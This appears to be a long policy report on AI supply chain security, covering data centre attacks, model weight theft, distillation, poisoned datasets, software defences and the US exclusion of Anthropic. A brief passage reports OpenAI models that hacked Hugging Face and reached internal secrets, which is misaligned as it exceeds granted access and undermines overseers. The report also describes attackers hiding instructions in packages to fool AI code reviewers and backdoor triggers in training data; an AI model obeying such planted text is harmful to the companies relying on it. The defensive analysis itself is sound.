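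Military and commercial users share less cloud infrastructure than that suggests. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft reserves whole cloud regions for the Pentagon in Iowa and Virginia, and that Amazon has similar regions in undisclosed locations. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, although contractors' data could have been in the Gulf.

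Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, adds that US rules require cloud companies to store defence data in the US or on military premises unless an official allows otherwise. It also says an army might want a data centre near the fighting because an AI system that supports fast operations can't wait long for answers. If any armed force used the Gulf sites, it was therefore more likely to run models there than to store files.

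American forces probably lost little, but the host governments were more exposed. Bahrain had moved about 85% of its government data to Amazon's Bahrain region, according to Amazon publications that DefenseScoop cites. It is not public how much of that data Bahrain also kept elsewhere.

### Why concentrated computing is a supply chain problem

The banks lost service without being hit by a drone, because they rented computing from a supplier that an adversary could hit and whose buildings they could not repair. The drone-module maker from earlier in this report would be in the same position if it rented its training machines in one region. After a strike there, drones already at the front would still recognise tanks, because the model is on board. But the company could not retrain the model when the enemy changed its camouflage, and if its only copy of the battle footage was in the damaged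 zone, it would have to start collecting footage again.

Large data centres are also hard to hide and protect. Their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, and much of the equipment they need, such as cooling units and generators, stands in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, says that destroying some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. An attacker with cheap drones could therefore shut down a site without hitting the servers.

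The UAE seems to have learned this lesson. It had planned a single 26-square-kilometre, 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi for itself and its American partners. It will now probably build most of the project as a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are also considering air defences, underground halls, and mountain caverns for military data. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

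Spreading computing across more sites has drawbacks, because each new site needs guards, power and fast connections, and those connections can fail. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea. Gorman warns that if an enemy damaged the cables and the places where they come ashore, customers might be unable to move their work abroad, even if servers there had spare capacity.

Sharing a data centre with an army adds a legal risk for civilian users. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that a data centre hosting military operations becomes a lawful target as a whole, including any servers that belong to banks. The Red Cross disagrees and holds that an attacker has to weigh the damage to the civilian servers.

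### What a thief gains from model weights

An intruder only has to read a file to steal a model, but to tamper with the model they must also change the file and get the changed version to the customer. Theft leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may never find out.

A thief who has a copy of a model can study it for as long as they like. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud detector, whose weights would help criminals work out which transactions it misses. An enemy with the exact weights of a drone's recognition model could design adversarial patterns against that model instead of a similar public one. The owner could make this work less useful by retraining the model, but would have no particular reason to do so.

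Small models are easy to smuggle out. A recogniser with 10 million weights, at one byte each, takes up 10 megabytes, which fits in an email. A language model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which a thief could send in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. Someone who steals a model that large usually wants the model itself, which a state could run without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

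The standard framework for judging how well a laboratory protects its weights comes from the research organisation RAND. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels based on which attackers a laboratory could probably stop. They identified 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

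| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

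The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, says that the laboratories do not publish which level they have reached and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These are designed mainly to stop attackers who don't work for a state, which corresponds roughly to level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well a laboratory should protect a model as it becomes more dangerous, but these recommendations don't show which level Google has reached.

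In 2026 a first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out strict requirements for level 5, which is meant for data centres that could "plausibly" withstand the most capable states. Laboratories can use the standard as a target, but its existence doesn't mean that any of them has met it.

One recent security failure did not involve a state. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had hacked Hugging Face, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the models also reached hundreds of secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

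Model weights are files that a company can lock up, but the know-how for building a model is spread across code, documents and people's heads. RAND warns in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of it away. RAND counts 44 ways to obtain this know-how and proposes five more security levels. In one case of such theft, a San Francisco jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

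### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can imitate a model without breaking into anything. It sends the model f a great many questions x, collects the answers, and trains its own model g to make

loss(g(x), f(x))

small, so that g learns to answer as f does. Engineers call this distillation. Laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a single account would not necessarily look suspicious.

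The three laboratories had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic competes with them, but it is well placed to count the accounts. Whether this was theft is more debatable, and Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over the line between theft and standard industry practice. Anthropic accepts that distillation itself is legitimate, so its complaint rests on the false accounts and on its ban on use from China. Neither the figures nor the accounts show that the Chinese government directed the copying.

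Leading models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and developers often hide these steps because they are valuable training material. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI's systems condense long conversations. The flaw let researchers move the hidden reasoning from one model to another, and might let someone copying a model get better training material for less money.

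For an adversary that wants to attack a weapon, an imitation of the model is less useful than the weights. A pattern that fools the imitation won't always fool the original, and the adversary can build an imitation only if it can query the original enough times. Anyone with an account can query a commercial chatbot, but an enemy would have to capture a drone to query the recogniser sealed inside it.

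## Which engineering defences work against which attacks?

Simple precautions would have stopped the attack on Mastra, in which North Korean hackers took over a maintainer's account and published malicious packages. Programmers who waited a week before installing new releases, or who told npm not to run install scripts, would have avoided it. Poisoned training data is much harder to stop, because most checks can confirm that a dataset is the one its publisher released but not that its contents are sound.

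### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its checksum, also called a hash, and combines this with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, hash(file))

Anyone with the publisher's public key can check that a signature belongs to a particular file. If somebody altered the file on its way to the customer, its hash no longer matches the signed one and the check fails. An attacker who breaks into a download site but doesn't have the publisher's private key can't pass off a changed file as the original.

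A valid signature means that whoever controlled the key signed this exact file, but that person may be a thief and the file may be harmful. The Mastra hackers didn't have to forge anything, because their stolen account had the right to publish. npm signs every package it accepts, but its signature confirms only that the customer's copy matches what the account uploaded. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a hijacked build system can also add malicious code and still produce valid signatures.

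Publishers can make accounts harder to steal by requiring a physical security key to log in. They can also require two maintainers to approve each release, so that one stolen account is not enough to publish one.

### Records of how software was made

A provenance record lists the source code used in a build, the instructions the build system followed and the file it produced. The build system signs the record, which makes it harder to fake with a stolen account. The Mastra hackers published their release by hand rather than through the project's automated pipeline, so customers' tools would have rejected it if they accepted only releases from that pipeline. To get past such a rule, the hackers would also have had to change Mastra's source code or take over the pipeline.

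The SolarWinds intruders took over the build system, so any provenance record it produced would have looked genuine. A reproducible build, which lets someone rebuild the program on a clean machine and compare the results, can expose this kind of attack. The SolarWinds backdoor was not in the company's stored source code, so a clean build would have differed from the compromised one. The company later began building its products in several separate environments and comparing the results.

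Rebuilding from the public source would also have helped with XZ Utils. The attacker put a crucial part of the malicious code only in the release archive, so anyone who built the tool from the public source would have got a harmless program. Comparing that build with the released one doesn't help if the malicious code is in the source itself, since both will contain it.

Training gives slightly different weights each time, so nobody can check a model this way from start to finish. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the work into steps. The drone-module maker could prepare its data and convert its model to 8-bit numbers a second time, and check that the results match exactly. Only the training step would then need other safeguards, such as hardware that certifies which program it ran or a signed record of the procedure.

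Another proposed defence is to repeat the training and check whether the result falls within the expected range. This is practical for a small recogniser. But a well-made backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a tampered model could easily fall within the range too.

### Inventories

A bill of materials is an inventory of software components. It helps a company find a package quickly once the package is known to be malicious, but it doesn't check the components itself. Microsoft told companies to look for easy-day-js, the malicious package behind the Mastra attack, in their projects' folders and dependency lists. A company with a single up-to-date inventory can do this in minutes.

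Inventories often have gaps. They usually list what is in a product, not the tools used to build it, so a list of LiteLLM's components might not have mentioned Trivy, the security scanner through which attackers probably got into LiteLLM. In 2024 Sheng Yu and colleagues ran four popular inventory tools on 7,876 open-source projects and found that the tools often disagreed about what the projects contained. They also showed that an attacker could write a dependency file that hid a package from the tools.

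An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. Cesarano and Monperrus criticise the proposed formats because they describe each component separately and don't record how components depend on each other. For example, an adapter works properly only with the exact model it was trained on. If a supplier replaces that model, the bill of materials may still look correct while the system gives worse answers.

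### Fixed versions, safe formats and isolation

A project can record the exact version and hash of every dependency in a lock file. It then keeps installing the same files until someone deliberately changes the lock file. Projects locked to an earlier version of Mastra did not receive the malicious release.

Customers can't stay on one version of a model that runs only on its provider's servers unless the provider agrees. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. They propose a lock file that would record the versions of an AI system's model, adapters, prompts and filters together, but the provider would still have to keep the old model available.

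The safest formats for downloaded models store only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. The best-known is Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. Unlike a pickle file, a Safetensors file cannot contain code that runs when someone loads it. The format does not protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights. Other files that come with the model, such as a chat template, also need checking.

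Isolation limits the damage when these measures fail. The script in easy-day-js could not have downloaded the hackers' second program on a build machine that could contact only npm and the company's own code store. The hackers would also have had less to steal from a machine with no publishing keys or cloud passwords. But many companies use one system to build programs, publish packages and export models, and that system holds the keys for all three.

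Running a new package in isolation for a day is weaker evidence that it is safe, because some malicious packages that AWS has seen stay inactive on test machines.

### Monitoring and fallbacks

Monitoring can catch an infected program when it contacts an unfamiliar server, but a tampered model may do nothing except give wrong answers. Suppose a model that recognises tanks normally misses 3% of them, and tampering raises this to 4%. An army would need to check the model's answers on about 2,000 real tanks to be reasonably sure that something had changed. If a backdoor affected only tanks with a white stripe, the miss rate would not change until striped tanks appeared.

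Even when users notice that a system's answers have got worse, they may not find the cause. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system in which engineers change the document index, a safety filter and the instructions to the model within the same two weeks. If the answers then get worse, the team cannot tell which change to undo. The remedy is to label every answer with the versions of all the components that produced it. Mainstream software for running models doesn't yet do this.

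A fallback that works without AI keeps a service going when the model fails or its owner no longer trusts it, though no fallback prevents theft. For the water utility described earlier, this could be a plain timer for the pump. Something has to trigger the switch to the timer, and a model that returns a plausible but wrong forecast won't do so. One simple rule would be to use the timer whenever the forecast is below half the lowest demand on record. An army can similarly keep the previous recogniser on each drone, though this doesn't help if both versions have the same flaw.

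### The defences compared

| Defence | Stolen publishing account | Hijacked build system | Poisoned dataset | Malicious code in a model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Does not help: the account can publish validly signed files | Does not help: the system signs what it builds | Limits: reveals changes made after signing | Limits: reveals a swapped file, not a malicious original |
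| Provenance records | Stops: the release has no pipeline record, if customers require one | Does not help: the record is genuine | Limits: helps trace the source | Limits: identifies the maker, not the contents |
| Reproducible builds | Stops: the package doesn't match the public source, if someone compares first | Stops: a clean machine gives a different program | Does not help: the model learns the same poison again | Limits: can check file conversion, not training |
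| Bills of materials | Limits: find affected machines afterwards | Limits: find customers with the bad version | Limits: find models trained on the data | Limits: find products that use the file |
| Fixed versions and delayed updates | Stops: others usually catch the release first | Limits: the attack may stay hidden for months | Limits: block later changes, but may preserve old poison | Limits: give scanners time |
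| Formats that cannot run code | Does not help: software packages need code | Does not help: programs need code | Does not help: the poison affects the weights | Stops: the file has no place for instructions |
| Isolation and minimal permissions | Limits: malware finds fewer keys | Limits: the altered program can reach less | Limits: a wrong answer can set off fewer actions | Limits: the code runs where there is little to steal |
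| Monitoring | Limits: may catch unusual connections | Limits: may catch the intruder's later activity | Limits: shows general decline, not a rare trigger | Limits: may catch unusual connections |
| Fallback without AI | Limits: work continues during the clean-up | Limits: a separate system can take over | Limits: useful once someone notices the errors | Limits: work continues on clean machines |

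### What helps against a poisoned dataset

In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, a guide for organisations that train or use AI. It recommends recording where data came from in a signed log that nobody can rewrite, checking hashes, signing each revision, encrypting data and limiting who can change it. It also recommends searching for anomalies before training. In 2026 NCSC New Zealand published joint guidance that extends the advice to models, software, hardware and outside services.

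These measures work well against someone who alters data in storage, but they are weaker if the data was already poisoned when it was published. Suppose an attacker gets 250 pictures of striped tanks, labelled as trucks, into a public collection before its publisher releases it. The publisher signs the collection, and the drone-module maker verifies the signature, records the source and fixes the version. The maker has followed much of the guidance, but its copy still contains the mislabelled pictures.

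The company could have people check a random sample of the pictures. In a collection of 328,000, like COCO, checking 1,000 gives about a 53% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned pictures, and checking 3,900 raises the chance to 95%. Checking 3,900 would take one person a few days, or less if they looked only at pictures of military vehicles. But this is practical only for a small collection. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 poisoned pictures among 400 million, people would have to check about 1.2 million.

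Inspecting training data only works if the inspectors can recognise poisoned examples. A tank labelled as a truck is an obvious mistake, but Carlini and colleagues chose pictures that matched their captions. A company is therefore safer if it keeps data from unknown sources out of the last stage of training and tests the finished model on its own footage. If it also records the source of every picture, it can remove everything from a supplier it learns is dishonest.

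### How many organisations follow such advice?

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) cites survey figures in which only 29% of companies say they are fully equipped against AI threats. Cisco sells security products, and the figure measures the companies' confidence rather than their use of any particular defence.

Publishers seem to adopt even easy defences slowly unless a registry or customer insists on them. In 2025 Andreas Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used the pickle file format, years after a safer one became available. Taylor Schorlemmer and colleagues compared four registries in 2024 and found that signatures were common only on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, which requires them.

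### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Updates also repair security flaws, and far more flaws were published in 2026 than before. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by 13 November. Another count had reached 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searches account for most of what the company is seeing.

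Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including some that no outside firm had checked, and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts the number of fixes at 421 around the start of September. At that pace of roughly 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need about three and a half years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

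Some reports don't need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In VulnCheck's comparison of findings that both Claude and maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to sort the serious reports from the rest.

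VulnCheck reports fewer fixes, 217, because it counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It is unclear why the ledger and Anthropic's total differ so much. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures and points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

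AI can also write fixes, but these need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models' fixes seldom blocked every route an attacker could take without breaking something else in the process. Some passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place, so a maintainer who accepted one could wrongly mark the flaw as closed. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and later models may do better.

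### Few flaws are ever exploited

Attackers exploit only a small fraction of published flaws. The usual figure, 1.4%, comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. The figure peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. Cornelißen reports that it was still about 1.4% in November. Flaws that AI helped to find were no more dangerous than others, since attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

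This ratio is only roughly the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the 495 were older and some flaws from 2026 will be exploited later. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate the ratio, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which increases the published total even if software is no less secure.

Even if attackers exploit a steady percentage of flaws, attacks increase as the number of flaws grows. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year and a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws. The danger is therefore growing, but much more slowly than the backlog. Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 security advisories, and attackers had exploited only one of the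 flaws before the release.

It therefore makes sense to choose which flaws to fix first. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Severity scores alone can't settle the order, because a critical flaw in an unreachable machine may be less urgent than a moderate one in a public website.

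### Wait, or update at once?

Waiting a week before installing new releases would have avoided the malicious versions of axios and LiteLLM, which were available for a few hours at most. It would also have protected Mastra's users, provided the wait applied to indirect dependencies such as easy-day-js. But it would not have protected SolarWinds' customers, because the backdoor went unnoticed for months.

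Security companies look for malicious releases without waiting for victims, so these releases could still be discovered if everyone waited before installing new ones. Microsoft's monitoring recorded the harmful easy-day-js six minutes after publication, and the first malicious Mastra package after eight.

The argument for updating quickly is that a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and attack anyone who still has the old one. Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for The Record, that Google's researchers found hackers are getting better at doing this with AI. The researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the increase mainly to fast attacks on flaws that already had fixes.

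Garrity describes attackers who broke in through flaws in LangFlow, a program for building AI workflows, and stole passwords and keys, probably including those for OpenAI and Claude. A company that put off a LangFlow update to avoid a supply chain attack could have lost the same keys through a known flaw.

Still, updates for most new flaws can wait a week. About 200 of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws within 31 days. For 23% of the flaws added to the list in those six months, attacks had begun by the day of publication, so even an immediate update might have come too late. Flaws typically joined the list after 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

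Many organisations are already slow to install fixes. The median time rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). An organisation that slow could wait a week before each routine update and still update faster than it does now, if it then installed the update promptly.

A sensible rule is to wait about a week before installing an update, but to install it immediately if attackers are exploiting the flaw it fixes and can reach the machine. Evidence for an exception should come from a source other than the publisher, such as CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, because hackers who have stolen the publisher's account could describe their own release as an urgent security fix. Isolating a machine makes waiting safer, since a flaw is less urgent if attackers can't reach it.

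New model weights rarely close a known security hole, so the main drawback of waiting to install them is lower accuracy. That loss may be large if an enemy has just changed its camouflage. An army could install the new model on a few drones first and keep the old one on the rest. This would reveal a model that fails generally, but not one that fails only when it meets a rare trigger.

### When an AI reviews the code

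An AI reviewer can look at all the updates that a large AI system receives, which are too many for people to read. If each of the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's example system had one update a month, there would be about 380 updates a day. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 64 hours to review one day's updates.

A reviewer can also look for attacks that are split across several packages. AWS has seen attackers put encrypted data in one package, the code to decrypt it in a second and the code to run it in a third. Each looks harmless to a scanner that examines packages separately. A reviewer that traces how the packages work together has a better chance of finding the attack, unless the decryption key is on the attacker's server and the malicious part stays unreadable until it runs.

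An AI reviewer may follow instructions hidden in a package, though AWS gives no figures on how often this happens. An attacker who knows which model a company uses can privately test different wordings until the model approves the package. The same wording may then deceive the model at every other company that uses it, whereas human reviewers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Removing comments and documentation before an AI reviews a package takes away the easiest places to hide instructions to the AI, though attackers can also put them in test data or in text that the program displays. Companies can reduce the harm by letting the AI block a package but not approve one that has failed another check. The AI also shouldn't have publishing keys or be able to run commands, so that an attacker who misleads it gains only a wrong verdict.

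Simple rules that don't interpret text are a useful additional defence because comments in a package can't influence the result. For Mastra, a program could have rejected the release because someone had published it by hand, because it added a dependency less than a day old, or because the public source code hadn't changed.

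## How do governments decide which AI suppliers to trust?

Governments mostly judge AI suppliers by who owns them and which country's laws they must obey, because nobody can fully inspect their products. The United States has banned Chinese AI from defence work on this basis. In March 2026 it also excluded an American company, Anthropic, which had refused to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic challenged the exclusion under two laws, winning in one court and losing in the other.

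### From Kaspersky to DeepSeek

The earlier model is the ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In September 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to start removing its products. An antivirus program can read every file on a computer and send suspicious ones to its maker, and Russian law could force Kaspersky to help Russian intelligence. The department published no proof that the company had done so. Congress wrote a ban into law that December. Kaspersky denied helping any government spy and sued. An appeals court ruled against it in 2018, finding that Congress was protecting government networks, not punishing the company.

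Congress used the same method against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in its defence authorisation act for 2019, and against Chinese AI in the act for 2026. Companies working for US defence or intelligence agencies may not use "covered AI" on those contracts, according to Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's guide to the act. The term covers AI from:

- DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports
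- companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under those countries' control or influence
- companies on either of two existing US government lists, one used for screening trading partners and one of Chinese military companies

The Kaspersky argument fits some uses of Chinese AI better than others. A contractor who types questions into DeepSeek's own app sends them to a company that has to obey Chinese law, but running the downloaded weights offline sends the company nothing. The developer could still have sabotaged the weights or trained in a flaw by accident, and CrowdStrike suspected an accident in the case of DeepSeek's insecure code. No test can rule out either possibility, so a ban is defensible, though nobody has publicly found such sabotage in a Chinese model.

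An ownership rule is hard to apply when a company can't easily trace which earlier models its own was built from. If the drone-module maker wanted to sell to the Pentagon, it could easily avoid models that Chinese companies publish under their own names. But if it bought a model from an American startup, it would have to find out whether the startup had retrained a Chinese one, and many models have no complete record of the models they came from. Freshfields expects that contractors and their subcontractors will have to certify that they comply. A company that knowingly made a false certification could face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who lie to get paid.

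The rule would not have stopped the attacks on SolarWinds, axios or Mastra, because in each case hackers compromised a legitimate supplier. Banning suppliers by nationality protects only against companies that a hostile state can give orders to.

In the 2026 act, Congress dealt separately with honest suppliers by telling the Pentagon to write security standards for AI that cover data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and monitoring. The Pentagon has to build these onto its existing rules, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which requires contractors to show that they meet security standards before they can win certain contracts. A new team led by the Pentagon's digital and AI office will write guidelines for evaluating models.

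The standards bind suppliers only once the Pentagon puts them into contracts, and Congress can change them in any annual defence act. Inspectors also can't confirm that a supplier's training data was clean when it arrived.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets a minister bar a supplier from public contracts for posing a threat to national security. The minister doesn't have to name a hostile state or show that anyone intends sabotage. But the minister normally has to tell the supplier first and then wait eight working days, which gives the supplier time to ask a court to suspend the decision.

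The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by how it is used rather than where the supplier is based. It classifies AI safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity as high-risk, and it requires makers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning and tampered pretrained models. The act does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes, so each member state decides which suppliers its armed forces can trust.

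### Approving software faster

Before a program can run on a Pentagon network, an official has to accept its risks in writing, which can take many months. In 2025 the Pentagon's chief information office launched the Software Fast Track to shorten the wait. Under the plan, vendors submit a bill of materials and an independent assessment, and AI tools help check them.

Careful vetting is slow. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Cloud companies and the Pentagon then run their own tests on each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision. Yet the Pentagon wants its vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release.

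There is a good argument for approving models quickly, because a model that waited 18 months for approval would be far behind the ones an enemy could download. But a faster process relies more on what the vendor submits and on AI reviewers that an attacker may be able to mislead. The Army's battlefield network, NGC2, reached field tests with applications that nobody had finished assessing.

Nobody can repeat an 18-month review for every new model, so the Pentagon has to review the company at length and each new model more quickly. As models change faster, it depends more on its judgement of the companies that make them.

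### Two laws for excluding a supplier

US officials who distrust a company can exclude it under either of two laws. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in its defence act for 2011 because it worried that global supply chains were exposing the Pentagon's networks to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can use it too.

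| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to the product or system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add a function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | A wider range of government information technology |
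| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Who hears about it first | Committees of Congress, with an account of the alternatives considered | The supplier, which can reply, unless the need is urgent |
| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
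| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" doesn't matter when a supplier has been hacked. If spies got into the drone-module maker's update server, an adversary could use its product for sabotage, and the Pentagon could exclude the company under either law even though the company had done nothing wrong.

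Sections 3252 and 4713 lead to different results when an honest supplier restricts how its product is used. For example, suppose nobody has hacked the module maker, but its contract forbids customers from using its recogniser in drones that choose targets without a human. No adversary is involved, so § 3252 doesn't apply. Under § 4713, the company itself counts as a "person", so the result depends on whether restricting its own product amounts to manipulating it. If it does, the government can treat unwelcome contract terms as a security risk.

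### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets by itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

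In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was planning to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

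On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to do so. The second threat treated Claude as essential, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, then wrote a four-page memo on the risk, dated 2 March. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, relying on both laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close"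 to agreement on a contract.

The Pentagon then gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude. The "supply-chain risk" label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Notice & Comment, a law blog, describes § 4713 as rarely used and contrasts it with the ordinary procurement channels the Pentagon could have used to end its relationship with Anthropic.

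### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company that states its contract terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped the law's safeguards. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although Pentagon rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

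Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers, and left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

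### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion under § 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its dictionary meaning, which includes skilfully operating or controlling something and requires no bad motive. For the majority, the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

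The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because Hegseth refused on 3 June to change the decision even after the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March and Anthropic had replied. In Britain, the supplier would normally have been able to go to court before the exclusion began.

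The two rulings can both be right about what the laws mean. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority found that it acted because Anthropic had rejected an essential contract term.

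The timing doesn't show whether the government excluded Anthropic for rejecting the term or for criticising the government's position, because Anthropic did both in the same statement. The government's best evidence is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being excluded. But Michael's own memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. He would not have needed that reason if the dispute had been only about contract terms.

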